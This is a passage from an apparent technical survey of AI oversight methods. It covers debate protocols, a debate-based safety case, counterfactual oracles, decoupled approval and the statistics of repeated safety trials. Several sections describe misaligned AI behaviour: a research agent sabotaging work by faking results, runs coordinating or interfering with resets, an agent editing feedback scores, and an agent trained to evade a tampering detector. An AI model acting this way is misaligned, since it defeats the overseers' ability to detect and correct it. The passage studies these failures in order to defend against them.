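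Cross-examination can stop a debater from exploiting vague claims by letting the opponent question isolated, earlier copies of that debater. Suppose a debater claims that a very long computation ends in a certain result. The debater describes the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point, and the opponent disputes either the first or the second half of the computation. They repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. But if the memory is too large to write down in the debate, the debater can describe it only loosely and fill in details later to suit whichever half is under attack. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask the copies for any single digit of the memory. Each answer can depend only on the question and the saved context, so the answers are equivalent to a complete written record of the memory, but nobody has to read the whole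 record.

Detectives use the same principle when they question suspects in separate rooms. The suspects, like the debater's copies, may agree on a story beforehand, but none of them may learn what the others were asked. The theory of interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a limited checker, offers a close parallel. A single prover can convince the checker of any true statement in PSPACE, and László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed around 1990 that several provers who can't communicate with each other extend this to NEXP. The parallel is limited because the PSPACE theorem for a single prover fails once the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. Debate avoids this problem by making the provers compete.

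### Asking the judge again

Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, accounts for the limited computing power of real models and the inconsistency of real judges. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the work.

The first debater carries out a task step by step. When a step needs human judgement, the first debater states the probability that a person would say yes. The second debater can stop the process at any step, and the judge then examines only that step. For example, in a review of research on caffeine and learning, the first debater leaves out a study, saying that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough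 to three-quarters.

This method puts the same question to the judge many times and treats each answer as an independent random draw. A supervisor who remembers the first answer can't provide independent draws, but a panel of raters can. Disagreement within the panel isn't a problem, because the method measures the share of raters who agree.

The number of judgements depends on a sensitivity constant, *K*. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. The published protocol draws 192*d*² log 100 judgements, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. For *K* = 1, that is about 20 million judgements of one disputed step. These constants were chosen for a proof and are not a recommendation, but even estimating a proportion to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, can take nearly 400 independent raters. The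 method needs raters only during training. After that, the system accepts the first debater's output unless the second objects.

In this model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "judge" to cover search results, sensor readings and the outputs of calls to other software, as well as a person. Asking 400 people about a caffeine study doesn't change the study, but calling a payment service 400 times to learn how often it accepts a refund could send 400 refunds. When queries can change the environment like this, debate needs to reset the environment as well as the debaters and the judge.

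Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, removes most of this resampling. A *prover* breaks a claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives each a probability of being true. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues there. A person judges only the last step. The theory assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, so it needs no repeated draws from the judge. This assumption excludes the inconsistency that doubly-efficient debate tries to handle.

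The method still resets the debater once, in the final round, when the prover has to answer "with no other debate context". This ensures that its final answers all belong to a single consistent proof. Buhl and colleagues note that the method lacks full cross-examination. A prover could define a term differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last step might not notice.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler method. Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions, whereas this method rewards it on each question by running the debate many times. Suppose a defender claims that most of the papers in a field support some assumption, and lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the defender has wrongly listed at least a sixth of all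 the papers, which is a quarter of those on its list. A challenger that picks a listed paper at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that doesn't support the assumption.

If the argument has three levels like this, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and about 190 runs have a 95% chance. With 99 papers at each level, checking every branch would take about 970,000 judgements. Remembering earlier runs doesn't help the defender, because the bound holds against any strategy as long as the defender can't predict the challenger's picks. However, the calculation assumes that the judge doesn't change between runs, so it no longer applies if the judge is tired by run 150 or has started to trust the defender.

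### Copies that remember

Cross-examination fails if anything that happens after the saved point reaches the copy. For example, if both debaters can write to a shared folder, the debater under attack can write there that the dispute is about the second claim, and a copy that reads this can give whichever meaning helps its side. Persistent memory can have the same effect even if neither debater intends to cheat, and so can cached calculations that are kept after the text they came from is deleted.

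Learning during use causes a different problem. If developers update the model between the original statement and the question, running the old text on the new weights means questioning a different debater. That debater may contradict an honest statement because it has learned something since, or it may already have adapted to the kind of ruling the judge is about to make. Developers can avoid this by saving the weights along with the context.

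The copy can also infer which claim is under attack from the question, for example if the opponent asks about the number 5 only when disputing the second claim. Asking the same questions in every debate, before anyone chooses a claim to dispute, prevents this. Engineers can also test for leaks by questioning many copies while the dispute is about the first claim and many others while it is about the second. If nothing leaks, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance.

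Copies of one model will often tell the same lie without communicating, so agreement between them doesn't show that information has leaked. Cross-examination doesn't prevent this. It only stops a debater from changing the lie after the opponent has chosen where to attack.

### Debating an action before taking it

Debaters can also argue about what to do, for example whether the operations agent should delete a record. The judge can rule before anything happens, but afterwards the company sees the outcome of only one option. If the agent deletes the record, someone may eventually discover that it was the last copy, but if the agent keeps it, nobody finds out whether deleting it would have been harmless.

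Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 900 are harmless and 100 would destroy a last copy. The judge approves 720 of the harmless deletions and blocks 180. It blocks 90 of the harmful ones and approves 10. The judge is right in 810 cases, or 81%. But the company sees outcomes only for the 730 deletions that the agent carried out, of which 720 went well, so the judge appears 98.6% accurate. Training on these outcomes can correct the judge's 10 harmful approvals but provides no evidence about the 180 unnecessary refusals.

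Refusing to delete a record usually does little harm, but some choices have no safe option. If a bank's agent must either freeze a customer's account or let a suspicious payment through, either mistake can be permanent. A debater can then win by predicting that the opposing option would be disastrous, because if the judge believes the prediction, the bank will never test it. Finding out what the rejected option would have done requires methods other than debate.

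### What the debate safety case relies on

A *safety case* is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it runs for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

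The argument has four main claims. The first is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, and the second is that an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers. The third is that the error rate will not drift above a set limit during deployment. To support this third claim, debaters argue over every action, for example over whether it is the right next step, and the developers retrain the agent on the results at regular intervals. Without this continued training, an agent that behaved well only while in training could behave differently once deployed.

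The fourth claim, tolerance of errors, is that the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every remaining error is deliberate, and argue that effective sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. For example, if the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes 10 bad actions per run. If sabotage takes 30, one run isn't enough, but three would be if the agent could carry its progress from one run to the next. The claim therefore depends on resetting the agent and the datacentre between runs.

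The sketch acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without exchanging messages because they use the same underlying model. Continued training also connects the runs, because each update to the weights carries something over to the next run even when the developers have erased every file. The developers are another connection, since the papers they remember reading influence what they ask next. Neither connection makes sabotage likely, but the third claim needs the model to keep changing and the fourth needs each run to be isolated, so a full safety case would have to show that both can hold.

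The check on the finished paper also relies on repetition. A version of the model trained to check papers debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three would be 0.1%. But if it passes because the judge has a blind spot, it will pass all three. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out in training and regard systematic ones as among the hardest parts of the case. Systematic mistakes also weaken Christiano's low-stakes bound by adding a loss proportional to the number of decisions.

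*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment, including this kind of work, for paying too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism is only partly fair to this sketch, because its third claim is entirely about deployment. But continuing to support that claim would require ongoing evidence that the training, the resets and the isolation were still working, and the sketch only begins to describe how to get that evidence.

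Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make the argument convincingly with current techniques. They also limit it to low-stakes settings. Where a few errors can do great harm, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. As one extension, they suggest holding debates about many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They think this might repair the third claim but only part of the fourth.

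### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

This extension points to the best argument for using debate on irreversible actions, which is that debate only has to rewind text, not the environment. Rewinding text is easy, and debaters can argue a hundred times about deleting a record without deleting it. Debate also includes an opponent rewarded for finding problems, which best-of-n ranking lacks. A plan that looks reasonable to a scorer may look worse once the opponent reports that one of the supposed duplicates has no backup.

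How much questioning earlier copies helps depends partly on the kind of knowledge involved. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts that people haven't learned. After seeing thousands of examples, a model might predict that a certain import job will corrupt a database but be unable to give reasons that a supervisor could check one by one, and rewinding the debate would not supply them.

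The more serious problem is *obfuscated arguments*, which Barnes described in 2020 after they had come up in debates between people. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many parts that both debaters can tell something is wrong but neither can find where. In the standard example, *x* is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but the dishonest debater claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. To refute this, the opponent must pick a range that contains one, then the right part of that range, and so on through hundreds of levels. This amounts to factoring *x*, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

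Resets let the opponent rewind and try another path, but they don't help here because there are far too many paths to try. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently.

Prover-estimator debate handles obfuscation by not requiring the estimator to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't reliably point to a probability that is badly wrong, so it earns little. The price is that some correct arguments fail too. If the conclusion depends on every subclaim being true, a little doubt about each one adds up to a lot of doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have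 only a limited effect on the conclusion. (The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability.)

Arguments for irreversible actions often lack this stability. Suppose the operations agent wants to permanently delete 10,000 duplicate records, and the company considers this safe only if none of them is a last copy. A single false subclaim would then overturn the conclusion. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the challenger would win by pointing out this sensitivity, even if all 10,000 records were duplicates. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Wrongly refusing is safer than wrongly approving when the company can keep the records, but it means the company can't use debate to approve the deletion even when it is harmless.

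The company can get a more useful answer by changing what the debaters have to settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for precise mathematical subclaims and leaving debate to the subclaims that need judgement. Similarly, a database query could count the copies of every record. The company could also put a 48-hour grace period on the deletions. The debaters would then argue about whether someone would notice and restore any wrongly deleted records in that time, which could be true even if some of the 10,000 deletions were wrong.

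## Counterfactual queries about actions that were not taken

After a debate about whether to delete a record, a company carries out one option and never sees the result of the other. A question about the other option is a *counterfactual query*, meaning a question about what would have happened, or how someone would have judged it, if the agent had acted differently. The obvious way to answer one is to rewind the environment and try the other action, but several proposals answer such queries, or train on the answers, without rewinding.

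### One history shows one outcome

Suppose the operations agent sends a customer a short renewal reminder, the customer cancels, and the company wants to know whether a longer email would have saved the contract. If *Y*(short) and *Y*(long) are the outcomes of the two emails, the effect of choosing the long one instead of the short one is *Y*(long) − *Y*(short), but the company observes only *Y*(short). Sending the long email now wouldn't reveal *Y*(long), because the customer has already read the short one and left. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, starts from the fact that we can observe the outcome of only one action in any one history.

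The company can replace the missing rewind with random assignment, a causal model or a judge's opinion.

Tossing a coin to decide which email each customer gets makes the two groups alike on average. So if 60% of those who get the long email renew, against 50% of those who get the short one, the long email raises the renewal rate by about ten percentage points. We can infer little from this about any one customer, because the figures would be the same if the long email persuaded 10% of customers to renew and put nobody off, or if it persuaded 50% and put off 40%.

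A causal model uses the observed outcome to infer the circumstances, then predicts what another action would have done in them. One task in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) is to find the heading that would have brought a boat to its mooring in the current it met. The learned model picked a successful command in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for an ordinary predictor that doesn't use the outcome. Even a planner with the exact simulator but without the outcome succeeded in only 14–23%, so the improvement came from information in the outcome. However, scoring these answers required replaying each event with the same disturbance, which nobody can do with a real current. The method also needs the outcome to reveal something relevant to the other action. A boat's drift does this because the same current would have pushed it on any heading, whereas keeping a record doesn't show whether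 it had a backup.

A judge can give an opinion on any action, including one that nobody has tried, but the opinion is only as reliable as the judge's prediction of what the action would lead to.

### An oracle that earns rewards only for hidden answers

Forecasts add a complication because publishing one can change the outcome. An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. If investors trust an oracle that predicts a company's collapse, they may withdraw their money and cause it. Training an oracle to be accurate could therefore teach it to make predictions that bring themselves about. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle* to prevent this. It works as follows:

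1. Someone asks about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
3. In most cases, the system ends the oracle's episode with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.
4. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic grader waits for the true value of *F* and then gives a reward such as −(*F* − *o*)².

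The average of −(*F* − *o*)² is highest when the answer *o* is the mean of *F*. Since the answer affects the reward only after an erasure, the best answer is the mean of *F* in the cases where nobody reads it. The answer can't change *F* in those cases.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with two diagrams. In the first, people read the answer, so an arrow runs from the answer to the world, but none runs from the world to the reward. In the second, the world affects the reward, but the answer doesn't affect the world. So neither diagram has a path from the answer, through people's reactions, to the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts the actual world and the world where nobody reads the answer in a single diagram and reaches the same conclusion.

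If the system hides each answer with 1% probability, then out of 10,000 answers it hides and grades about 100 (usually between 80 and 120), and people can use the rest. If five of the 100 graded answers are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. This is a useful check on common questions, but a type of question that comes up only ten times has a 90% chance of never being graded.

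Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's predictions were hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a prediction was public, the company made 70% of the profit it would have made with the prediction hidden, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict what profits would be if its predictions were hidden, so its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones.

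Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this is the wrong world to ask about, because anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. In the example, the prediction that would come true once published is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But sometimes more than one prediction would come true if published. Heitzig imagines a startup for which announcing either a 10% or a 90% chance of success would prove correct, so an oracle that picks between them is choosing the startup's chance of success. Heitzig proposes reporting a range fixed by a rule instead. For the company above, if investors react to a range no more strongly than to the values in it, the range would run from 6, the profit with no announcement, to 10.5.

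The counterfactual oracle's answer is thus one end of Heitzig's range. Which figure is more useful depends on the question. If the operations agent's employer asks how many records it will lose this year, it wants the figure for a year without a warning, so that it can act to prove the forecast wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about risk forecasts in general. An investor deciding what a share will be worth after the forecast comes out needs a figure that accounts for the forecast's effect. Heitzig's method also has to estimate how people would react to announcements that nobody makes, which Heitzig lists as an open problem because we can observe the outcome only of the announcement actually made.

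### Random training episodes and random reviews

Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the counterfactual oracle is close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a model produces an output, a program compares it with a correct label, and training reduces the difference. An erasure means that the system has picked the current question as a training example. Safety depends on two further conditions. The label must form without any influence from the model's output, and training must continue throughout deployment so that the model can adjust when the questions change.

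Dai originally wrote that reward hacking can't happen if a simple, secure program does the grading, but later changed position. In the discussion below the post, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects that the grader is still a physical system that a capable enough model might interfere with. Dai adds that two models could behave identically in training even though one minimises the true error and the other minimises whatever number the grader records. Their behaviour would differ only when the second got a chance to alter the record. Even the first might act to make the outcome match its prediction. The design needs a model that predicts as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does, and random erasures don't guarantee that training produces one.

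Paul Christiano's *counterfactual oversight* applies the same randomisation to human review. For every decision, the system predicts a human reviewer's verdict and acts on the prediction. A person then reviews a few decisions chosen at random, and the system trains on those verdicts. If the operations agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and the chance of review is 1%, the reviewer sees about ten a day. Each review can take hours, because the agent doesn't wait for the verdict.

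Decisions are drawn for review after they are made, so a system that can't predict the draw can't behave well only when it will be checked. The reviewed decisions are also a random sample of all decisions, so the training data stays representative of the cases the system meets in use. A fixed training set collected before deployment has neither property.

Nothing needs to be hidden in this version, and the reviewer can comment on options that the agent rejected. But the system learns from a person's opinion instead of from what happened. The guarantee also concerns average behaviour. If one decision in 100,000 is disastrous, there is a 99% chance that nobody reviews it, and even a review would come too late to stop it.

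### Approving one action while executing another

Training an agent on a person's verdicts gives it a reason to influence them. Suppose the operations agent can either file a record, which its supervisor would score 1, or edit the feedback database so that every score shown that day rises by 10, which the supervisor would score 0. If the agent receives a score for whichever action it takes, filing gives a score of 1 and editing gives 0 + 10 = 10, so training will make the agent edit the database more often.

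One solution is for the supervisor to score each proposed action before the agent executes it, so that the action can't affect the score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe this arrangement but consider it impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Their *decoupled approval* gets a similar benefit without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It executes one and asks the supervisor to score the other, called the query action. Training changes the probability of only the query action, according to its score. The score can arrive after the executed action has taken effect.

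The table shows the scores that reach the learning algorithm.

| Action the agent executes | Score when the query is "file the record" | Score when the query is "edit the database" |
|---|---|---|
| File the record | 1 | 0 |
| Edit the database | 11 | 10 |
| Average, if it executes each half the time | 6 | 5 |

Editing the database still raises the scores, but by the same amount for both queries. The average score for filing remains 1 higher, which equals the supervisor's preference. As with the missing group mean in OpenClaw-RL, adding the same amount to every possible score leaves the average update unchanged, though it makes individual updates noisier. The agent may still edit the database occasionally early in training, but training does not reinforce this behaviour.

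The proof assumes that tampering shifts all scores in a state by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the scores of queries about those actions. Suppose the agent's edit adds 10 points only to queries about editing the database. If the agent executes the edit with probability *q*, those queries score 10*q* on average, while queries about filing still score 1. Training then favours the edit if *q* is above 10% and filing if it is below. This fits the suggestion by Uesato and colleagues that the method may still work if such actions are initially rare enough.

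The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in this world encodes the agent's feedback score, and the agent can push the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the score the agent receives ever differs from the true score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
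| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The remaining 6% is probably accidental, since the agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks tampered at the same rate. In a second pair of agents, which used a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from a step before decoupling, which was to score each action on its own merits so that the agent gained nothing by setting up later chances to tamper. The obvious alternative, training against a tampering detector, taught the agent to evade it. The detector had caught an earlier agent in nearly every episode, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered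 undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are good evidence about incentives but almost no evidence about human supervisors. The "supervisor" was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so it could estimate the long-term value of any action, whether or not the action was taken. Training took about 100 million steps.

### Actions that the data never contain

A company might hope to avoid both hidden answers and expert judges by analysing its logs. Suppose it wants to know how well action *a* works in states like *s*. If the agent chose *a* there with a known probability *P*(*a* | *s*), and nothing else about the situation influenced the choice, the company can estimate the value from *N* decisions as

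(1/*N*) × the sum of [outcome / *P*(*a* | *s*)] over the decisions where the agent chose *a*

Dividing each outcome by the probability that the agent would take the action makes up for the decisions where it did something else. If the agent archives a record in 2% of 10,000 similar cases, the company has about 200 outcomes and each counts 50 times. If it archives one in 10,000, the estimate rests on about one outcome with a weight of 10,000. If it never archives, the company has no outcomes to weight, and a longer log doesn't help. The agent must sometimes have taken the action in similar states, a requirement statisticians call *overlap*.

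The overlap assumption fails for the actions that a company most needs to know about. A company won't let an agent delete the last copies of data at random to see what happens, so *P*(*a* | *s*) is zero by design. Even a single trial would be unacceptable, and it would provide very little information. It takes about 300 trials without harm to show with 95% confidence that an action does harm less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 5%, running 300 trials would do harm about 15 times.

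The logs can also seem to satisfy the condition when they don't. If an agent has only deleted records that had backups, a log that doesn't show which records had backups can make deletion look safe in general. The same problem arises when rollouts are matched only by the page they reach.

Asking for a forecast conditional on each action doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a health authority asks how many infections there will be with social distancing and how many without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that such a forecast has a unique correct value if publishing it affects infections only through the choice of policy. This deals with self-fulfilling predictions, but the authority adopts only one policy, so only one of the two forecasts can be scored. A forecaster could predict anything about a policy the authority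 will never choose without affecting its score.

The counterfactual oracle faces the same requirement. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 call for questions to put to oracles, applies this to research funding. The funder promises to fund two teams at random and compare them after a year if the answer is hidden, so the oracle can predict which team would do best. Random grants are affordable, but the equivalent promise for the operations agent would be to delete a last copy whenever the oracle's answer was hidden.

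A causal model can predict the effects of actions that do not appear in the logs, but only by relying on assumptions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that a model can fit every recorded transition perfectly while ignoring the action, for example by storing the record as a lookup table. A preference for simpler models usually rules out such models, especially if the record includes random exploration. A forbidden action is never explored, so the prediction depends on how well the model generalizes from other actions. It may generalize quite well if the reason for the harm is simple. For example, a database manual explains what deletion does, so predicting its effect doesn't take hundreds of trials. Prediction is harder when an action's effects depend on facts that nobody wrote down.

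### When several oracles answer at once

An erasure hides one oracle's answer, but other oracles may be answering the same question. Suppose two separate firms run counterfactual oracles on the company that would make a profit of 6. Each hides its answers independently 1% of the time. When the first hides its answer, the second's is still public in 99% of cases, and investors react to that. So the first oracle learns to predict profits in a world that the second has influenced, and the second does the same with the first. If both predict *o*, the average profit in the episodes that count is

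0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6*o*) + 0.01 × 6

This equals *o* when *o* is about 10.4. A single counterfactual oracle would answer 6, and a fully self-confirming prediction would be 10.5. So although each oracle follows the design, the two together recreate almost all of the influence that hiding was meant to remove.

Armstrong and O'Rourke anticipate a version of this problem and forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. *Contest* similarly bars other oracles from working on the same problem unless the proposer can show why it would be safe. A commenter on Dai's post observes that separate firms could solve the problem by using the same random draw, so that all their answers are erased together. In the example, both oracles would then learn to answer 6. This fully solves the problem when one organisation runs every oracle, but it works poorly for competing forecasters in a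 stock market, who have no reason to share a draw and may not know of one another.

Long-range questions make coordination harder. A participant in *Contest* suggests asking an oracle to predict the most useful message that its users would write to themselves a week later. If the users consult another oracle during that week, its answer can enter the message, and that answer can in turn depend on a later oracle. A hostile AI system, or anything else that gains control of a later link in this chain, could then shape what people read now. The proposed remedy is to stop using oracles after an erasure for as long as the hidden forecast runs, and to compensate customers from "erasure insurance". This breaks the chain only if everyone who uses an oracle whose answers might matter takes part.

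*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) instead tries to address the problem through the wording of the question. It would ask a model to predict a world in which a random number generator had produced the value that means "ignore the output" and no other powerful AI systems existed. The instruction is clear, but as AI becomes more common in the real world, the imagined world resembles it less and there is less evidence to check the prediction against.

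### When no answer may be hidden

Suppose the company asks the oracle whether someone is about to attack its database. If one answer in 1,000 would prevent a loss of $5 million, hiding 100 answers costs an expected $500,000. The company could exempt security questions from erasure, but the oracle would then never receive a grade on them. Good performance on the graded questions would no longer be evidence of good performance on security questions, because the graded questions would not be a random sample from a set that includes them.

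One participant in *Contest* notes that an oracle can't learn to predict a disaster that would disable its own grader, because it would receive no reward afterwards. Its forecasts could look reassuring only because they leave out such disasters.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in its model of the world. The oracle plans each answer as if nobody would read it, but people read every answer, so none are lost to erasure. Real erasures also showed what happens without an answer, so the model now needs that information from another source. Years of incidents at companies that had no oracle are a reasonable source for questions about attacks on databases, but there may be no source for a new kind of question.

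*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also avoids hiding answers. It proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding, penalising or selecting it for what happened after people used its predictions. The predictor can still estimate the effects of publishing an answer, because the design treats publication as an outside intervention, like a choice made by someone else. Where several answers would each come true, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can audit. This is probably the best approach for important questions, because every answer remains usable and training never rewards the predictor for steering events. But the safety argument covers only one predictor at a time, and the paper leaves interacting predictors to future work. The paper also measures safety against what the data support,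 so the guarantee doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal.

Counterfactual oversight has less difficulty here because it doesn't require withholding the response to the suspected attack. The agent can respond at once, and the reviewer can examine the response the next day. This works for questions that a person can judge without seeing what would have happened otherwise.

### When the judge can't foresee the result

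Counterfactual oversight and decoupled approval both depend on a supervisor who can judge actions that were not taken. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval in their theory and acknowledge that decoupling makes accuracy harder to achieve. The supervisor can't observe the results of the queried action, as they could if they were scoring the executed one, so they have to imagine them, possibly while looking at the results of a different action.

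Decoupled approval prevents the agent from corrupting the supervisor's judgement, but it doesn't improve that judgement. Suppose the agent can merge two customer databases with either of two tools, and the supervisor prefers one without knowing that it drops accented characters without warning. Decoupled approval will teach the agent to prefer that tool too.

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger steps, such as "merge the databases", because people find these easier to evaluate than individual commands. They also suggest having the trained agent help the supervisor, or using debate, where a debater who knew about the accented characters could bring them up. Christiano's reviewer also has more time, and could spend a day testing both tools on copies of a few records before giving a verdict that the agent then learns to predict. But the more the reviewer relies on what happened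 after the real merge, the more the agent's action can influence the verdict, and the evidence still covers only the tool that the agent used.

The company can measure the supervisor's foresight on actions the agent takes by recording a forecast before each action and comparing it with the result. If the supervisor correctly predicts the effects of 200 merges, the company has some reason to trust the supervisor's opinion of the next merge. Those predictions are a much weaker reason to trust the supervisor's opinion about deleting the original databases afterwards, because the company has never allowed that and has no forecasts about it to check.

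## Testing a system by repeated trials

A company can also learn about actions it has never allowed by letting the operations agent attempt them many times in a sandbox and counting how often the agent does permanent damage. Most safety tests of AI systems produce such a count, for example no lost records in 300 runs.

To turn the count into a failure rate for the live system, testers have to assume that every trial starts from the same state (or from states drawn at random from those the agent will meet in use) and that the trials are independent, with nothing carried over from one to the next. Testers therefore need to reset the system between trials, and a missing reset can make an agent look far safer than it is. Suppose the agent always deletes the last copy of a certain record, and the testers forget to restore the database between trials. The agent deletes the record in trial 1, so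 it can't delete it in trials 2 to 300. The testers count one failure in 300, although the true rate is 100%.

Trials may not be independent even when every reset works. If the 300 runs are 100 repeats of each of three situations, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the situation, the testers have effectively made only three trials. At the usual 95% confidence, three trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials without a failure.

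### How many clean trials are enough

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that *N* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*N*, fewer than one test campaign in 20 would produce no failures. The true rate may be far lower than 3/*N*, or zero.

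Suppose the company wants a 99% chance that the agent will take a million live actions without a permanent error. Solving (1 − *p*)^1,000,000 = 0.99 gives a failure rate per action, *p*, of about 1 in 100 million. Showing a rate that low takes about 300 million trials without a permanent error.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still compatible with them | Chance of a million live actions without a failure at that rate |
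|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Practically none |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 99% |

The company therefore needs about 300 times as many trials as live actions. At 1,000 trials a day, the trials would take about 820 years, but 10,000 sandboxes each running one trial a minute would finish in three weeks. So the computing time may be manageable, but it is much harder to come up with 300 million independent situations that resemble the live ones.

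A single failure raises the bound from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, so the company would need about 470 million trials. If the developers retrain the agent to remove the fault, they have a new policy and, strictly speaking, must start counting again.

These numbers apply to testers who know nothing about the agent except the count. A company that removes the agent's permission to delete gets the same assurance about deletions without running trials, provided the permission system works.

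### One success or no failures

Testers often give a model several tries at each task, then report either the chance that at least one try succeeds or the chance that all of them do. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 97% and four tries, the first is more than 99.99% and the second is about 89%. With 100 tries, the chance that all succeed is only about 5%.

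The at-least-one measure suits a mathematician who can discard wrong proofs. When there is only one try, the single-try rate is the relevant figure, because the at-least-one measure counts retries that nobody will get. Most agents face a long series of decisions with one try at each, so their chance of getting every decision right is closer to the all-tries measure.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Each question came in a family of four close variants, and in every family these models got at least one try right. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. For the least reliable model, the gap between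 the two family measures was 80 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

The questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because the team kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often models fail in everyday use, though they show that a model with a high single-try score can still be inconsistent across tries. Resets also take no work in this test, since each try is a fresh prompt with no tools.

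A single-try success rate also can't show whether failures are random or tied to particular situations. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If the first always fails on the same 3% of questions, it also answers 97% correctly on all four tries. If the second has an independent 3% chance of failing on each try at any question, it answers only about 89% correctly on all four. Failures tied to particular situations are easier to manage, because a company that finds them can send those cases to a person.

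### Forecasting failures that no trial has shown

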